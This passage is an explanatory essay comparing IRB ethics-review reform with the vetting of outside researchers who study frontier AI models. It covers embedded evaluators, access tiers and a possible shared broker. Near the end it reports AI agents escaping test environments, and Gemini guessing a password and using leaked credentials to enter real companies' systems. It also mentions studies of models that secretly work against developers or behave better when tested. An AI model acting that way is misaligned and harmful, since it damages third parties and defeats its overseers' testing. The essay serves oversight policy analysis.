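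The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants to let these researchers go elsewhere for review. It describes a rare-disease study that needed only stored samples but took two and a half years to get approval. The university discouraged the researchers from writing their own application and made them use a staff writer, who took six months to write a first draft. The researchers then received contradictory requests for changes. IFP described the study to an independent board, which thought it would almost certainly be exempt from full review and estimated a fee of $1,105 and a wait of about seven days.

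Being able to move the study to another committee would have solved the problem here. An appeal wouldn't have helped, because nobody had refused the study. A deadline might not have helped much, since the UK's 30-day limit starts only once the committee has a complete application.

IFP proposes letting federally funded investigators choose any registered board that meets conditions their university has set in advance, such as accreditation. The university would then have to rely on the chosen board automatically, under a standard agreement, and couldn't repeat the ethics review. IFP would also stop universities from paying for their boards out of overheads. Instead, each grant would include a visible charge for ethics review, which the investigator could spend on the university's board or another one.

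IFP's evidence that this would save time is thin. It compared review times from one VA medical center between 2009 and 2011 with those published by BRANY, an independent board founded by four New York medical centers. It assumed the VA center was typical based on informal conversations with academics. It also cites the INVESTED trial, in which the figure for local review came from a single site. Its evidence on price is stronger. IFP collected fee schedules from 44 universities and found that they charged companies about as much for an initial review as independent boards did, although independent boards charged more for continuing review.

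### Would more choice weaken review?

IFP expects competition to improve the boards. It argues that a careless board would risk failing a federal inspection, but these inspections are rare, particularly OHRP's. It also argues, correctly, that nobody has shown university boards to be ethically better than commercial ones, though nobody has shown them to be worse either.

IFP knows this, and asks for more inspections, a better-staffed OHRP and compulsory accreditation. But it says its plan needs no new certification or enforcement bodies, and it rejects reforming university boards instead, partly because the government lacks the capacity to monitor them. If the government can't supervise university boards closely enough to make them faster, it may also struggle to stop competing boards from becoming too lenient.

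The plan would also weaken another safeguard, the hospital's right to turn down a study that an outside board has approved. A hospital could still refuse a study if it lacked the staff or equipment, but not because it thought the study was unethical. If it had an ethical objection, it would have to complain to OHRP or the FDA, and the study would pause while they investigated. This would stop hospitals from redoing the ethics review when they decide whether to take part, but a hospital that had spotted a real danger would have to persuade a federal office to act.

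IFP's draft rule also doesn't require an investigator to tell a new board about an earlier refusal. The UK can offer a second opinion with less risk because the same service manages both reviews and neither committee is paid. A cautious American version could let a researcher leave a board only after a refusal or a missed deadline, and require the next board to see the first board's reasons. The deadline would also have to cover the time spent preparing the application, or the researchers in IFP's example would still have been stuck.

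IFP's draft changes less for multisite studies than its summary suggests, because it keeps the Common Rule's provision on who selects the single IRB. A university would have to accept its investigator's choice of board, but the federal department funding the study could still choose a different one.

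## What does the IRB record suggest for approving outside access to AI models?

A university researcher whose IRB is too slow can at least hope to use another one, but someone who wants to study an AI model in depth usually has to ask the company that built it. Anyone can query a commercial model, but safety research may require an unreleased version or records of how the developer trained it. Access approval is the decision whether to let an outside researcher study a model in ways not open to ordinary users. Developers still make nearly all of these decisions, each deciding separately.

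### Who decides now?

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. It also has voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for a user. CAISI had early access to the product and later found two security flaws. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after more work it built them into an attack that succeeded about half the time.

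Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names both institutes as outside evaluators in its *Voluntary commitments*, along with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models. Developers have also run programs that give selected researchers free credits or, for security work, fewer restrictions. Under all these arrangements, the developer decides who gets access, even when the evaluator is a government.

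In September 2026, after AI agents broke out of several companies' test environments, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Both companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to external auditors (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

Terms were harder to settle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

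On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

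Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier for now. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which differ considerably.

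| Evaluator | What it will study at OpenAI | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
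| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team and chooses which employees they may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI picked credible evaluators. But he argues that short projects with no access to the company's internal chat provide much less than employee-level access, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

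### What does deeper access include?

With black-box access, a researcher sends a model questions and reads the answers. White-box access lets the researcher inspect the model's internals, including the numbers it learned in training and the calculations that produce an answer. Gray-box access covers only some of these internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. It also covers the ability to train a model further and "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

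If a model declines to explain how to make a poison, a black-box test may not reveal whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. A researcher could find out by asking a helpful-only version. If that version gives good instructions, the public's safety depends on the original model's refusals continuing to work.

Developers restrict access partly because the same version would be useful to a poisoner. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses misuse along with trade secrets, the staff time required and the risk of delaying a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders rarely receive a new model more than a few weeks before launch.

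Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion was to have employees watch embedded evaluators at work. But evaluators may most need the information that a company most wants to protect. For example, an unusual training method might give a company its commercial advantage and also teach the model to hide its mistakes.

METR has security rules meant to reassure developers. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026, which it disclosed in August. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

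### Could someone else vet the researchers?

Researchers with no special access who tested commercial models for dangerous behavior could break the terms of use, and then lose their accounts or face legal action. In an early proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research that followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbor would stop developers from closing researchers' accounts because of such work.

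Someone still had to decide which researchers were acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to leaving this to the "sole discretion" of the companies, which was Meta's and Anthropic's policy at the time. As one alternative, they suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies decide which researchers' accounts to protect. This would have divided the work much as a reliance agreement does, but it would have protected researchers only while they used models that were already public.

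By 2026 the debate had moved to access inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, published an open letter in September with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would require developers to use several evaluators, whose pay couldn't depend on their findings and who had no other significant business with the developer. Evaluators would also have protection from retaliation, including continued funding after an unflattering report.

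Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, didn't meet the condition about other business. Faculty is part of the consulting company Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation.

The signatories said how independent an evaluator should be, but they didn't propose a body to choose one. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, doubts that its own members are independent enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces their links to the AI industry through donors, board members and former employees. METR, one of the organizations he discusses, takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access and free use of their models.

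The European Union already has independent vetting for a related kind of research. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data held by very large online platforms and search engines. The regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. If the regulator approves the request, the platform or search engine has to supply the data.

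The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that supplying it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, makes the final decision. Researchers therefore can't choose a country with a lenient regulator, but one office can become a bottleneck.

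Researchers have been able to apply for nonpublic platform data since October 2025. Sharing this data can violate people's privacy, but it doesn't carry the same risk as giving someone access to an unrestricted model that can help plan a cyberattack.

### How similar are the two problems?

From here on, the comparison extrapolates from IRBs to AI, except for points credited to named authors. It can help identify what might go wrong with a shared approver, but not how often.

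The most obvious similarity is that one project can need separate approval from each institution involved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each decided which of its confidential information METR could publish, so the project needed four sets of permissions.

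Developers also differ in the access they give outsiders. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic but can study only one training run in the first phase of its work at OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that its members often had different aims and approaches when they used outside assessors. Some of these differences may be justified because the companies' models and security systems differ, just as state law can justify different consent forms. We can't tell how much of the variation is arbitrary, because nobody has sent the same request to many developers the way researchers submitted one genetic study to 31 IRBs.

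Money creates a conflict of interest in both systems, but it may favor approval in one and refusal in the other. A drug company that pays an IRB wants its study to go ahead, but an AI developer may not want the study at all, because the results could embarrass it. If developers choose and pay the approver, it might turn away critics and welcome researchers who rarely find fault. If researchers choose and pay the approver, it might trust them too readily, which is the usual worry about commercial IRBs and their customers.

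Unpaid researchers can feel this pressure too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's conflict-of-interest standard can't stop evaluators from softening their findings in the hope of being invited back. METR similarly acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions to its four-company report, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to veto the public report.

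An IRB and an access approver also protect against different harms. Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An access approver has to consider those effects, such as whether someone could use what they learn to get around a model's safeguards. It also has to consider leaks and the developer's legal duties to its customers. A study of how well a model can talk volunteers out of getting vaccinated would need both approvals, because a trustworthy researcher can still treat participants badly.

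A hospital that joins a drug trial usually isn't the subject of the research, whereas an AI developer is. The STAR-2 study was closer to the AI case because its nurses recorded failures at their own hospitals. All of the hospitals allowed it, but the results were unlikely to threaten any hospital's main business.

An AI developer could turn away a project that a central body had approved, just as a hospital can decline to join a study that the single IRB has approved. Under the EU system, by contrast, the law requires platforms to cooperate. Without a similar law or a binding contract, an independent approver could save developers some work but couldn't force them to grant access.

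### One project and four developers

Suppose a university team suspects that AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. To find out how common this is, the team wants to run the same experiment on models from four developers, which requires white-box access to each model.

The team could apply to each developer separately or to a broker, an independent body that checks the researchers and their plan for all four developers. The table assumes that the developers have agreed to accept the broker's checks but can still decline to take part.

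| Arrangement | Who can delay the project? | Who can refuse it? | Who can wrongly approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approval | Any of the four developers | Each developer, for its own model | Each developer, for its own model |
| One broker chosen by the team | The broker, then any developer | The broker, unless the team finds another; each developer, for its own model | The broker, for every developer that relies on it |
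| One broker assigned to the project | Whoever assigns the broker, the broker itself, then any developer | The broker, unless the team can appeal; each developer, for its own model | The broker, for every developer that relies on it |
| The only broker there is | The broker, then any developer | The broker, with no alternative; each developer, for its own model | The broker, for every developer and every project |

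Suppose a team needs separate approval from four developers, who take 4, 6, 8 and 20 weeks to approve the project and set up access. The team can start with the first model after 4 weeks, but can't compare all four until week 20. If each developer independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is 41 percent.

Refusals could also bias the results. The developer whose model behaves worst has the most to lose from taking part, and if it refuses, the others' results will make the industry look better than it is. In METR's four-company project, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information. All four stayed, but readers of a future report might not know which companies had withdrawn.

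Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make separate access even slower. If the team needed eight weeks inside each company, visiting all four would take 32 weeks, even if every developer approved the project on the first day.

**A broker chosen by the team.** If the broker takes 8 weeks and each developer then needs 4 weeks to set up access, the team has all four models by week 12. But relying hospitals often repeated work the single IRB had already done, and developers might do the same. If each developer still carried out its full process after the broker finished, the team would get the last model in week 28, later than with no broker.

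A standard agreement could prevent some of this by stating what the broker decides and what each developer may still check. For example, a developer would have good reason to check its own security arrangements but little reason to verify a researcher's degree again. The four developers would also have to accept the same broker, because the team would still need four applications if each developer insisted on a different one.

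Being able to choose a broker helps a team whose current one is slow or unreasonable. It also helps an applicant whose plan deserved refusal, since a second broker may not know why the first objected. If there are only a few brokers and they agree to share refusals, disclosure should be easier than under the rule the FDA once considered for IRBs.

A public agency could assign each project to one of several brokers. Brokers then wouldn't lose business by being strict, as long as their funding didn't depend on how many projects they approved. Developers also couldn't steer critical studies toward an unfriendly broker.

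But the outcome could depend on which broker the team got, as the British committees' split over the trial in premature babies suggests. Letting the team appeal to a second broker, who could see the first one's reasons, would give it a way around an unusual refusal. As in the UK, appeals wouldn't correct a mistaken approval.

With only one broker, every applicant faces the same rules, and anyone it rejects can't turn to a more trusting competitor. But a mistaken rule would affect every project. If the broker decided that experiments involving further training were too dangerous, no outside researcher could run them at the four developers unless a developer made an exception. The broker's files would also contain details of research at every company, which would make them a tempting target for thieves and add to developers' fears of leaks to rivals.

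### What if the applicant is lying?

Suppose someone poses as a safety researcher to get help with cyberattacks, and each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of being fooled. If the four developers decide independently, the impostor has a 34 percent chance of getting access to at least one model. If a single broker decides for all four, the chance is 10 percent, but an impostor who fools the broker gets access to all four models.

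The impostor gets an average of 0.4 models whether there is one decision or four. In a drug trial, a mistake that puts patients at risk in four hospitals is roughly four times as bad as one that affects a single hospital. But one capable model may be enough for a cyberattack. If so, four separate decisions give an impostor four chances to do nearly all the damage, which makes the safety case for a single reviewer stronger for AI access than for IRBs.

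That advantage holds only if the impostor gets one try. An impostor who could apply to three brokers in turn, without telling any of them about the others, would have a 27 percent chance of getting all four models. The chances in this example are invented, and real reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. A convincing fake university web page might fool every developer. Similarly, none of the three IRBs in GAO's undercover test questioned the fictitious researcher's résumé.

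An access approver should therefore verify who applicants are, which many IRBs leave to someone else. It could also grant limited access at first and extend it as the work proceeds.

Protection against impostors should be easier to test than protection of research participants. Reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether an experiment is too dangerous, but whether an applicant exists is a matter of fact. An auditor could send several brokers the same mix of genuine applications and applications under false identities, then count how many of each kind every broker approved. The genuine applications are needed because a broker could catch every impostor by refusing everyone.

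An audit of this kind wouldn't show whether developers were turning away research because it might embarrass them. To make that easier to detect, developers could agree to refuse an approved project only for listed reasons, such as a specific security risk, and to explain each refusal to the broker in writing. The EU rules for platform data work similarly, except that the regulator can overrule the company.

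### A fault at a shared contractor

Developers already share some contractors, and in 2026 a mistake at one of them affected several companies. Irregular, an Israeli startup, tested models' hacking skills for Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. In one of these tests in May, Google's Gemini was supposed to get information from a fictional company, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. A real company had the same name, and a configuration error had left the model with internet access.

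Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In two other runs, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. Google said the model stopped in all three cases once it identified the systems as real.

Meta also disclosed that its model had broken into an outside organization's systems during testing. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* quotes a statement in which Irregular called the Google incident the "same issue" that companies had already reported.

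These incidents show how one organization's error can affect several developers at once. A broker that failed to spot an impostor could spread the damage in the same way. The incidents aren't evidence about access approval, though, because they concern how Irregular set up its tests, and nobody had let in the wrong researcher.

A shared contractor can also warn every affected developer at once. Irregular said it notified them all in late July. The public found out much more gradually, because each developer made its own announcement. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google was the last to disclose. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it hadn't thought the break-ins warranted public disclosure, because they had caused the companies no harm.
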